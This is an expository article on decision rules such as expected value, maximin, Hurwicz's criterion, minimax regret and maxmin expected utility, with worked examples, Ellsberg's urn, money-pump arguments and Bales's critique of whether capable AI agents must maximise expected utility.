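# Maximin, worst-case and expected-value decision rules as models of AI agent behaviour

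## How do expected value, maximin and the other decision rules differ?

A decision rule is a method for choosing among options when the results are uncertain. Under the most familiar rule, maximising expected value, the chooser weights the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these up for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Under maximin, a much more cautious rule, the chooser compares options only by their worst results and takes the one whose worst result is best. Economists and statisticians worked out most of the alternatives to expected value in the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers now use the same rules to describe artificial agents, because two agents with the same information and goals can act differently if they follow different rules.

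A *state* is one way the unknown facts might turn out, an *option* is something the agent can do, and a *payoff* is what the agent gets from a given option in a given state. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, treats an option as a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so a small decision problem fits into a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. Using such a table usually means assuming that the agent's choice does not affect which state comes about, which Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, calls act-state independence. This assumption holds when the states are tomorrow's possible weather, but it may fail when they are the moves of an opponent who can anticipate what the agent will do.

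### Risk and ambiguity

Under *risk* the agent knows the probability of each state, as with a fair die. Under *ambiguity* it does not know the probabilities, or knows only that they lie in some range. This difference may not matter in practice, since an agent that lacks a probability can use its best guess. The statistician Leonard Savage gave that idea its standard form in 1954. He showed that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, it behaves exactly as though it had assigned a probability to every state and were maximising expected utility. Whether a capable agent has to obey such axioms is disputed.

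In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a case in which many people do not behave that way. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and each of four bets pays $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
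| III: on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. In both cases they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one in three for bet I and two in three for bet IV. No assignment of probabilities can produce this pair of choices. Preferring I to II means that P(red) is greater than P(black). Preferring IV to III means that P(black) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) greater than P(red), which contradicts the first preference. A dislike of risk cannot explain the choices either. All four bets have the same two prizes, so an agent that maximises expected utility prefers the better chance of the $100, however much it dislikes risk.

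Ellsberg put his bets to colleagues and seminar audiences "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Some, including the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, followed the axioms. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, made choices that violated the axioms and stood by those choices even after thinking through the conflict.

### The classical rules

Write x(a, s) for the payoff of option a in state s, and p(s) for the probability of state s. The *expected value* of an option is

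EV(a) = Σ p(s) · x(a, s),

where Σ stands for a sum over all the states. *Expected utility* has the same form,

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(x(a, s)),

except that a utility function u first turns each payoff into a number that expresses how much the agent cares about it. If a second $1,000 matters less to the agent than the first, its u flattens out as payoffs rise.

The other classical rules do without probabilities. The mathematician Abraham Wald brought *maximin* into statistics in the 1940s. The agent chooses the option with the highest value of

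min over s of x(a, s).

Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* sums up maximin as an instruction to assume the worst, and stresses that Wald's version is for an agent with no idea which states are more likely. The rule can also handle hard constraints. If breaking a constraint has a payoff of minus infinity, a maximin agent will never choose an option that might break it, provided that at least one option is safe in every state. Many texts call the same rule "minimax", because someone who counts losses instead of payoffs will minimise the maximum loss.

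*Maximax* is the optimist's counterpart, in which the agent chooses the option with the highest value of max over s of x(a, s). Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed in 1951 to blend the two. With a weight w between 0 and 1 on the worst case, the agent maximises

H(a) = w · min over s of x(a, s) + (1 − w) · max over s of x(a, s).

Setting w to 1 gives maximin and setting it to 0 gives maximax. (Hurwicz put his own symbol, α, on the best case, while Hill puts it on the worst, so published values need some care.)

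*Minimax regret*, which Sinn (1980) credits to Niehans in 1948 and Savage in 1951, starts from hindsight. The regret of an option in a state is its shortfall from the best choice available in that state:

r(a, s) = (max over b of x(b, s)) − x(a, s),

where b runs over all the options. The agent takes the option whose largest regret, across all states, is smallest.

### Four rules, four choices

Each of these rules can select a different option. In the table below, the three states have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the bold figures mark the winner under each rule.

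| Option | State 1 (0.7) | State 2 (0.2) | State 3 (0.1) | Expected value | Worst payoff | Best payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | **3** | 3 | 17 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2.0 | 0 | **20** | 8 |
| E | 8 | 2 | −4 | **5.6** | −4 | 8 | 24 |
| R | 4 | 2 | 14 | 4.6 | 2 | 14 | **6** |

An agent that maximises expected value takes E, because 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 5.6. A maximin agent takes S, whose payoff is never below 3, and a maximax agent takes G, which could yield 20. A minimax-regret agent takes R, because it falls short of the best available payoffs in the three states (8, 3 and 20) by only 4, 1 and 6. Every other option falls short by at least 8 in at least one state.

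Under Hurwicz's rule, the choice depends on w. Option G scores 20 − 20w, R scores 14 − 12w, and S always scores 3. The agent therefore chooses G when w is below 0.75, R when w is between 0.75 and 11/12 (about 0.92), and S when w is higher. Option E has the highest expected value, but the agent never chooses it because its score, 8 − 12w, is always six points below R's.

The case for E depends heavily on the 0.7 probability. Sinn argues that an agent who knows nothing about the probabilities of n states should assign each one 1/n. With three equally likely states, E's expected value drops to 2, the lowest of the four, while G and R tie at about 6.67.

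Under minimax regret, removing an option the agent would not have chosen can change its choice among the rest. In the same table, the agent chooses R. If option E is removed, the best available payoff in state 1 falls from 8 to 4, so G's largest regret falls from 8 to 4. R's stays at 6, so the agent switches to G. Ellsberg remarks in a footnote that an agent guided by regret violates Savage's axiom of complete ordering, and this switch is an example.

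Hurwicz's rule, like maximin and maximax, gives no weight to payoffs between the best and the worst. The essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* derives this result from axioms that look harmless. Preferences are transitive, and an option that does at least as well in every state is at least as good. Which state carries which payoff makes no difference, and neither does splitting a state in two if each option pays the same in both halves.

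An agent comparing (0, 0, 20) with (20, 20, 0) can merge the first two states, because neither option distinguishes them, and compare (0, 20) with (20, 0) instead. These differ only in which state carries which payoff, so the agent must be indifferent. But (20, 20, 0) is also a relabelling of (0, 20, 20), so the agent must be indifferent between (0, 0, 20) and (0, 20, 20), although the second is never worse and is better by 20 in one state. Anything in between, such as (0, 7, 20), must be equally good too. If we add the natural requirement that the agent strictly prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better, the axioms contradict each other. The relabelling axiom seems the one to give up, because it expresses total ignorance, and an agent with any idea which states are likelier has no reason to accept it.

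### When the agent knows a range of probabilities

Someone facing Ellsberg's urn does have an inkling. Exactly a third of the balls are red, and the chance of black lies somewhere between 0 and two thirds. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave an axiomatic foundation to a rule for this situation, *maxmin expected utility*. The agent keeps a set C of probability distributions and chooses the option with the highest value of

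min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(x(a, s)).

If the $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, bet I has an expected utility of 1/3 under every distribution in the set. The lowest expected utility of bet II is 0, if the urn has no black balls. The lowest for bet III is 1/3, if it has no yellow balls, and bet IV has an expected utility of 2/3 under every distribution. An agent that follows the rule therefore prefers I to II and IV to III, which is the common pattern. As Ellsberg had already pointed out, maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret do not predict this pattern. All four bets have the same best and worst payoffs, and the regrets match within each pair, so an agent following any of those rules would be indifferent between the bets in each pair.

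Most of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms are standard. Certainty-independence weakens the usual independence axiom, requiring only that mixing two options with the same sure thing, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. The agent's caution comes from the uncertainty aversion axiom, which says that if the agent is indifferent between two options, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. In the urn example, tossing a fair coin to choose between betting on black and betting on yellow gives a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so an agent that dislikes ambiguity will welcome the hedge.

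The size of the set determines how cautious the agent is. Troffaes notes that the rule reduces to expected utility when the set contains a single distribution, and to maximin when it contains every distribution. The four-option table illustrates the cases in between. Suppose its payoffs are utilities, and the agent is sure that state 2 has probability 0.2 but knows only that the probability q of state 3 lies between 0 and some upper limit. Option E then has an expected payoff of 6.8 − 12q, and R has 3.6 + 10q. If the limit is 0.2, the lowest expected payoff is 4.4 for E and 3.6 for R, so the agent still takes E. If the limit is 0.3, E's lowest expected payoff drops to 3.2, so the agent takes R. If the agent admits every distribution over the three states, it takes S.

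The rule can also lead to a choice that no single probability would support. Troffaes describes an agent choosing among six options before the toss of a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 per cent. The agent takes the option with a sure payoff of 2.35, even though for every chance of heads in that range some other option has a higher expected payoff.

Hill reports a sharper objection. An agent that regards every composition of an unknown urn as possible ranks a bet on that urn below a bet on an urn known to contain one winning ball in a hundred, which looks extreme. A narrower set of possible compositions avoids the problem, but the agent might use it either because it has further beliefs about the urn or because it has a greater tolerance for uncertainty. Hill cites a theorem that, between two agents with the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty than the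 other exactly when its set contains the other's. The set therefore reflects both beliefs and tolerance for uncertainty, so an observer cannot infer an agent's beliefs from it.

A milder version of the rule, like Hurwicz's, gives some weight to the highest expected utility in the set as well as the lowest. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested it on data from 154 people who had divided money among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of one third, and the probabilities for the other two were unknown. The best-fitting weight on the worst case clustered just above one half, the value at which the model reduces to expected utility, so the average person showed only mild aversion to ambiguity. People also differed a great deal. This model fit better for 42.9 per cent of them, while a model with one fixed probability for each state fit better for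 44.8 per cent. These results agree fairly well with Ellsberg's description of his respondents, who don't expect the worst but act "as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than they really think.

### Risk aversion is not maximin

A maximin agent differs in kind from an extremely risk-averse one. *Risk aversion* means preferring the less spread-out of two gambles with the same expected amount of something, such as money, and a concave utility function is enough to produce it. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its money, and it is offered an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as the utility of a sure $25. That $25 is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. It is only half the gamble's expected value of $50, so the agent is risk-averse even though it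 maximises expected utility.

The two agents respond differently to a change in the probabilities. If the chance of winning rises to 99 per cent, this agent's certainty equivalent rises to about $98. A maximin agent would still prefer one sure cent, because the gamble's worst outcome is still nothing. Curving the utility function does not change a maximin agent's choices either, because the ranking of options by their worst outcomes stays the same as long as more money means more utility.

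Still, an agent that maximises expected utility can come as close to maximin as one likes. The neatest demonstration uses *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA, meaning risk aversion that does not change with the agent's wealth (some researchers have proposed it as a safety measure for AI systems). The utility function is u(x) = −exp(−αx), and the positive coefficient α sets how risk-averse the agent is. To find the certainty equivalent of a random payoff X, look for the sure amount with the same utility as the gamble has on average, and solve for it. With E[ ] for the average over outcomes and ln for the natural logarithm, the result is

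CE = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)].

Adding a fixed sum to every payoff raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that sum, so wealth drops out of the comparison.

When α is small, the certainty equivalent is approximately the expected value minus α/2 times the variance, so it tends to the expected value as α goes to 0. Let m be the worst payoff and q its probability. The worst outcome alone contributes q · exp(−αm) to the average inside the formula, so the certainty equivalent is at most m + (1/α) ln(1/q). It is also at least m, so it tends to m as α grows.

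The even chance of $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of about $38 at α = 0.01, $6.93 at α = 0.1 and $0.69 at α = 1. In the four-option table, with payoffs in dollars, a CARA agent chooses E when α is below about 0.15, R when α is between about 0.15 and 1.43, and S when α is higher.

Probabilities stop mattering only in the limit, as α grows. If a gamble pays $100 but has a one-in-a-million chance of paying nothing, an agent with α = 0.01 values it at almost exactly $100. At α = 1 the agent values it at about $13.80, which is very cautious but still far above the zero that a maximin agent would assign.

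### A few terms from game theory

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such criteria as ways to play against an opponent called Nature. Treating the environment as an opponent is harmless when an agent faces only weather or dice, but other agents have payoffs of their own and may respond to what they expect. A player's *strategy* is its plan for choosing actions, possibly at random. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, each of which is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its strategy alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

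A player's *security level* is the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the other players do, and its *maximin* strategy is the one that guarantees that payoff. Sniedovich also uses "security level" for the worst payoff of a single option. In a game, a *minimax* strategy instead keeps the opponent's best achievable payoff as low as possible.

Suppose two players each choose between formats A and B. If both choose A, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria.

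The first player can protect itself by playing A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time. It then earns an average of 2 × 1/3 if the other player chooses A and 1 × 2/3 if the other chooses B, so its security level is 2/3. To hold the second player's payoff down, it must instead play A two thirds of the time, which limits that player to an average of 2/3 whichever format it chooses. The maximin strategy is not a best response to most opponents. Against someone who always plays A, it earns a third of the 2 that the first player would get by always playing A too. In a two-player zero-sum game, maximin and minimax strategies are the same, because holding the opponent's payoff down also holds one's own up.

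## Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice, though a contested one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main problems for it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that an agent cannot compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Some AI researchers have argued that these problems matter little for predicting how agents will behave, because an agent that departs from expected utility exposes itself to losses that a capable agent would not accept.

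### What it means to follow a rule

People who call an agent an expected utility maximiser usually mean only that it chooses as if it multiplied probabilities by utilities, whether or not it stores and multiplies these quantities internally. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) adopts this weaker reading because an agent's internal workings make no difference to a prediction about its behaviour.

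As-if descriptions are rarely unique. In the four-option table of the previous section, an agent that takes S could be following maximin or could be a CARA agent with α above 1.43. An agent that takes R could be minimising its largest regret or could be a CARA agent with a smaller α. Observing more of an agent's choices only partly resolves this ambiguity.

In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000) worked out when maximin can describe everything an artificial agent does. Their agent faces a finite set of states and knows only which of them are still possible. Its policy assigns an action to every such set of possible states. The policy has a *maximin representation* if each action can be given a value in each state so that the agent always takes the action whose lowest value over the possible states is highest.

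For an agent with two actions, such a table exists exactly when the policy is *closed under unions*: if the agent takes the same action when the possible states are U and when they are W, it also takes that action when every state in U or W is possible. Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate this with Alex, who likes only Swiss chocolate and finds an unmarked bar. He eats it if he knows that it is Swiss or American, and also if he knows that it is Swiss or French. Closure under unions then requires him to eat it when it could be any of the three, and by the same reasoning when it could come from any of six countries. Maximin accounts for these choices by treating a missed Swiss bar as Alex's worst outcome.

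But Alex could equally be maximising expected utility. This would be so if the six countries were equally likely, eating a Swiss bar were 8 units better than leaving it, and eating any other bar were 1 unit worse. With all six countries possible, the 8 units in favour of eating outweigh the 5 against. The same method works for any two-action maximin policy without ties. We rank the states by how much they matter to the maximin agent and give them utility gaps such as 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that each gap is larger than all the smaller ones combined. However, an expected utility maximiser can behave in ways that no maximin agent would. If eating a Swiss bar is only 3 units better and eating any other is 2 units worse, it eats the bar when there is one alternative to Switzerland and leaves it when there are two. In this setting, then, an observer can find evidence against maximin but never evidence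 that favours it over expected utility.

With more than two actions, Brafman and Tennenholtz need a further condition, *closure under chains*, which works like transitivity for dislikes. If an agent dislikes jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain, and skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow, it must dislike jogging in warm weather more than walking in the snow. They also prove that a policy has a maximin representation exactly when it has a minimax-regret representation, though the two representations use different tables of values. This equivalence assumes a fixed set of actions, and removing one can still make the two rules choose differently, as when removing option E moved the minimax-regret agent from R to G.

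These theorems matter in practice because a table of values can be much smaller than a full policy. With 20 states, a designer writing out a full policy would need an entry for each of the more than one million possible sets of states. A table giving the value of two actions in each state has 40 entries.

Beliefs are just as hard to infer from choices. According to *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023), the standard *representation theorems*, such as Savage's, give us no way to work out what an agent's probabilities are. They also make expected utility theory useless as advice. If an agent's probabilities are by definition whatever makes it an expected utility maximiser, telling it to maximise expected utility cannot change anything it does.

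### The exploitability argument

Omohundro, in 2008, and later Yudkowsky gave versions of an argument that advanced AI systems will behave like expected utility maximisers. Bales reconstructs it using four axioms, which apply to prospects (probability distributions over outcomes):

- *Completeness*: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
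- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the probability goes to the same third prospect.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility. An agent that breaks one may be open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. If it starts with an apple and pays a penny for each swap, it ends up with an apple again, three pennies poorer. The argument is that breaking any of the axioms exposes an agent to a money pump, and that advanced AI will not be exploitable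 in this way, so it will satisfy the axioms. Bales adds a third premise, that knowing this would help us predict what the AI will do, because the argument would be of no use without it. He rejects all three premises.

Bales found money-pump arguments in the literature for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only a weaker one for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up B for a gamble that might end in C, however small the chance. Such an agent will pay a penny to remove any risk of C, whether it is 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent or smaller. The agent does not lose for certain, because the penny removes some risk, although the purchase may look foolish.

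A maximin agent breaks continuity in this way. It also breaks independence, because it becomes indifferent between any two options once each carries a chance of the same disaster. An agent that first minimises the chance of a catastrophe, then maximises expected profit among the options that tie, breaks continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. The exploitability argument gives no reason to think that a capable AI could not be this second kind of agent.

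Completeness is also disputed. Thornley argued in 2023 that, without further assumptions, no theorem shows that an agent that avoids sure losses must maximise expected utility. An agent might have no preference between a holiday and a painting, and still have none when someone adds $10 to the holiday. An indifferent agent would prefer the holiday with the $10, so this agent's preferences are incomplete. It might swap the holiday plus $10 for the painting, and then the painting for the holiday alone, losing $10. But it can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. Ruling out such an agent requires assuming that it would not adopt this policy. Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model behaviour, though he leaves the issue open.

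He argues that advanced AI would not necessarily avoid exploitation, because the drawbacks of doing so may outweigh the benefits. Many company boards decide by majority vote and evidently survive fierce competition, even though majority voting can produce circular preferences. For example, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y, while Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. A money pump does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Anyone that determined could also use fraud or threats, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent against those.

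Satisfying the axioms also has drawbacks. Exact maximisation over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, and training effort spent on coherence can't go towards other skills, such as financial reasoning. An AI with circular preferences might not even want a coherent successor, because that successor would pay for swaps that the original regards as harmful. Bales concludes that optimisation may push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, mostly in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a real danger. I don't think this argument gives good reason to expect more than that.

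The remaining premise, that the conclusion would be informative, fails because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, the agent that paid three pennies to get its apple back could assign high utility to holding a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. To predict anything with the theory, we have to restrict the utility functions that an AI might have, which requires knowing how people build and train it.

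### A sure loss under maxmin expected utility

Cautious rules may still be exploitable. Maxmin expected utility, the rule that fits Ellsberg's urn, can lead to a sure loss in two steps. Suppose an agent values money in proportion to its amount and knows only that the probability of some event A lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone offers it a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and A occurs, or if the coin lands tails and A does not occur. If A has probability p, the ticket pays out with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Its expected value is $50 whatever the value of p, so the agent buys it for $49.

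If the coin then lands heads, the ticket pays only if A occurs. It is worth between $10 and $90, so its worst-case value is $10. If the coin lands tails, the ticket pays only if A does not occur, and its worst-case value is again $10. Either way, the agent sells the ticket to the first buyer who offers $11, so it is certain to lose $38 overall.

An expected utility maximiser would never do this, because it has a single probability for A. It would sell at $11 after heads only if that probability were below 0.11, and after tails only if it were above 0.89. The maxmin agent does it because the unseen coin works as a hedge, like the coin toss between black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn, and the agent loses that hedge once it sees how the coin landed.

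An agent can avoid this loss in several ways. For example, an agent that plans ahead foresees that it will sell the ticket for $11, so it declines to buy. But it then passes up a ticket that it values at more than the price. If it already owned the ticket and expected the buyer to turn up, it would pay up to $39 not to see the coin.

An agent that can bind itself does better, because it buys the ticket and keeps it whatever the coin shows. An agent can get the same result without outside help by updating differently. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* describes rules due to Hanany and Klibanoff that adjust the set of distributions after new information so that the original plan remains the best one. (Infra-Bayesian updating takes a related approach, tracking payoffs in the branches that did not happen.) The drawback is that two agents with the same initial beliefs and the same new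 information may end up with different sets of distributions, just because they had different plans.

Epstein and Schneider restrict the set of distributions from the start. In the ticket example, the restricted set must allow the probability of A to differ between heads and tails, so it includes a distribution that gives A probability 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails. This makes the ticket worth $10 even before the toss, so the agent never pays $49 and avoids the loss. But it must now treat a fair coin as possibly correlated with A, so it can no longer use the coin as a hedge.

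Siniscalchi explains why every remedy has a drawback. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it is willing to carry out the plan it judged best at the outset. It is *consequentialist*, in his sense, if its later choices depend only on what can still happen. An agent can fully satisfy either property with any attitude to ambiguity, but it can satisfy both only with a restricted range of attitudes.

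### Refusing free information

In a 2009 critique of this literature, the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to consequences like the agent paying not to see a coin. They thought such consequences should make people who share Ellsberg's preferences reconsider those preferences. Their main example, recast for the urn in the previous section, gives an agent a choice between bet III, on red or yellow, and bet IV, on black or yellow. Before choosing, the agent can find out for free whether the ball is yellow.

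Without the information, a maxmin agent prefers bet IV, as before. If it learns that the ball is not yellow, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3, so it switches to bet III. Before the agent learns anything, this policy is equivalent to choosing bet III all along, which might win with a probability of only 1/3. An agent that foresees the switch therefore declines the free information.

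Siniscalchi replies that this agent is weighing the benefit of information against the drawback of leaving the decision to a later self with different preferences. It does not object to the information itself, and if it could commit to bet IV in advance, it would not mind learning whether the ball is yellow. Information can't hurt any agent that can commit, because it can always commit to ignoring what it learns.

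He adds a case in which the information would be useful. Suppose the second bet pays on black alone, and the agent can choose between the two bets after hearing whether the ball is yellow. If the agent committed in advance to bet on black when the ball is not yellow, and on red or yellow when it is, it would secure a 2/3 chance of winning. Without commitment, it will bet on red or yellow in both cases, so it does not benefit from the information.

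Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated the appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away his cigarettes is fighting a physical urge, whereas a way of handling ambiguity is a mental construct that the agent can drop if it leads to trouble. Siniscalchi answers that the theory should deal with preferences that a person has already thought over and kept, and that a taste for dynamic consistency is just another taste. This seems a fair defence of the agent's rationality, but it is less useful for predicting how capable agents will behave. An agent that forgoes a 2/3 chance because it cannot commit has a reason to change, whether or not it is irrational. However, that is a reason to acquire the power to commit, which need not involve giving up the maxmin rule.

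### Rules that reject their own choices

A single bad sequence of trades is also rather weak evidence against a rule, because the rule might make up for the loss in other sequences. In *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) describes a very risk-averse agent that could face either of two sequences of bets. In one, it declines two bets that together would have guaranteed a profit of £1. In the other, both bets depend on the same outcome and carry a real risk. If the agent is equally likely to face either sequence, then by its own standards declining every bet is the best policy it could carry out.

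This suggests testing a rule differently, by applying it to the choice of a policy. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) imagine an agent that must leave instructions, perhaps for a stockbroker, before it knows which decision it will face. They call a rule *self-undermining* if choosing in the way it prescribes is impermissible by its own standard.

Their example for maxmin expected utility, which they call Γ-maximin, again uses Ellsberg's urn. The agent is equally likely to face either of two decisions, and its utility is proportional to money.

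| Decision | Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1E | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| First | 1F | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
| Second | 2E | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
| Second | 2F | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

Under the maxmin rule, the agent picks 1E in the first decision and 2F in the second. If the ball is red, the policy of making both picks pays £10 or nothing with equal probability, an average of £5. It also averages £5 if the ball is black or yellow. The opposite policy, 1F and 2E, averages £6 whatever the colour. The maxmin rule therefore ranks the opposite policy higher, so the agent would tell its stockbroker to make the opposite choices to the ones it would make itself.

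Expected utility maximisers do not have this problem, provided that their choices do not affect the state of the world. The expected utility of a policy is an average over the decisions that might come up, so picking the best option in each decision also maximises the average. Worst cases do not average in this way, because the urn that is worst for one option may be the best for another, and the two effects can cancel out.

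Rules that accommodate the *Allais preferences*, another common departure from expected utility, run into the same difficulty. Suppose an agent has an 11 per cent chance of being offered a choice between a safe £1 million and a gamble that pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. If the agent gets £1 million when the choice does not arise, many people would tell the broker to take the safe option. If it gets nothing when the choice does not arise, many of the same people would tell the broker to gamble. The choice, if it arises, is the same in both cases, so whichever option the rule favours at that point, in one of the cases it will have favoured telling the broker to take the other.

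The examples depend on particular odds of facing particular decisions, and an agent that is certain which decision it will face has no conflict. Pettigrew and colleagues also have a more general result for the maxmin rule. The result assumes that the agent has precise probabilities over the decisions it might face, and that those decisions are varied enough for ties in expected utility to have probability zero. Any policy that the rule permits must then agree with expected utility under some single distribution in the agent's set, except perhaps in decisions that have no chance of arising.

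This is probably the best argument for expected utility in this literature. Under those conditions, a maxmin agent that chose its whole policy in advance would look like an expected utility maximiser from then on. But the conditions are demanding, and it is odd to suppose that an agent has only a range of probabilities for the colour of a ball but an exact probability for every decision it may face.

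*E-admissibility* and *maximality* are more permissive rules, and neither excludes all the policies that comply with it. Under E-admissibility, an option is acceptable if it is best according to at least one distribution in the set. Under maximality, an option is unacceptable only if a single alternative beats it according to every distribution. Both rules can still exclude policies that pick at random among the acceptable options, which pushes the agent towards consistently using one distribution.

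Plain maximin passes the test. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, points out that an agent that might face any decision at all might face one in which every option yields the lowest possible utility. Every policy then has the same worst case, so maximin permits all of them, including the policy of using maximin. Maximax and Hurwicz's rule also recommend themselves. Passing is weak support for a rule that excludes almost nothing, but Pettigrew shows that maximin still passes when one adds a ban on options that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

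A maximin agent can incur a sure loss when it evaluates choices one at a time. If it can have either 1 unit of utility for certain or a gamble that gives 3 units if it rains and nothing otherwise, it takes the certain unit. It does the same when the gamble gives 3 units only if it stays dry. It ends up with 2 units, but taking both gambles would have given it 3 in any weather.

### If expected utility is only an assumption

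Many arguments about AI do not need a proof that capable agents maximise expected utility. Some recent work on whether AI agents would seek power by default assumes that agents maximise expected utility and derives the consequences. The conclusions apply to any agent that expected utility describes well, however it came to be that way, so the failure of the exploitability argument does not undermine them. They still depend on what the agent values, because any behaviour is compatible with the assumption unless utilities are restricted in some way.

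Part of the reasoning also applies to other rules. If more power means more options, more power never leaves an expected utility maximiser worse off by its own standards, because it can still do what it would have done before. The same is true of a maximin or maxmin agent that can commit to a plan. A maxmin agent that cannot commit may prefer fewer options, just as it may prefer less information, because it does not trust its later choices. For a minimax-regret agent, a new option can change the ranking of the old ones, so the reasoning does not apply directly.

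Maximin agents can be much less willing than expected utility maximisers to take risks for power. An expected utility maximiser may accept a 1 per cent chance of ruin if the prize is large enough, but a maximin agent will refuse the gamble however small the chance of ruin, as long as staying put can't lead to anything as bad.

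## When is it realistic to assume the worst?

Outside textbook problems, almost every option carries some risk of ruin. Someone deciding whether to go out might die in a fire at home or in traffic. If every option could end in the same disaster, a maximin agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Its behaviour therefore depends on which scenarios it takes into account.

### Which scenarios count

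Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagined someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is death. A maximin agent takes the New York job however safe the flight and however good the job in Chicago. Harsanyi objected that this makes its behaviour "wholly dependent on some highly unlikely unfavorable contingencies". By the same reasoning, the agent could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Its choices violate the continuity axiom discussed in the previous section.

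The example works only if the agent has no chance of dying in New York for any other reason, an assumption Harsanyi mentions in passing. If the agent also considers that a taxi might hit it there, both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally. If it considers the taxi but not the plane crash, it moves to Chicago. The agent could break ties by comparing the second-worst states, but then its ranking would depend on how finely it divides the states. For example, splitting the crash into one on take-off and one on landing would give Chicago two fatal states to New York's one.

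To predict a maximin agent's choices, you have to know which scenarios it considers. Leaving out a scenario because it is too far-fetched is a judgement about probability, and much of maximin's appeal was that it needed no such judgements. Soares similarly notes in *Knightian uncertainty* that when people talk about the worst case, they usually mean something like losing a bet. The real worst case is that everyone is wrong about physics and something unimaginably bad is about to happen, and nobody can plan around that.

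### Soares's objections to maxmin expected utility

Maxmin expected utility avoids some of this trouble, because the agent's set of distributions can limit the probability of a far-fetched scenario without excluding it. But Soares argues that the rule does not make an agent cautious. In his main example, the Game of Drawers, an agent faces one of two boxes, has no idea which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

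| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average: $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average: $5) | Gain $10 |

Box 1 is worse whichever drawer the agent opens, so the lowest expected payoff is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. A maxmin agent therefore opens drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 per cent of cases. Soares expects that most people would open drawer B. In his view, the maxmin agent is too defensive about one kind of uncertainty and gambles freely on the rest.

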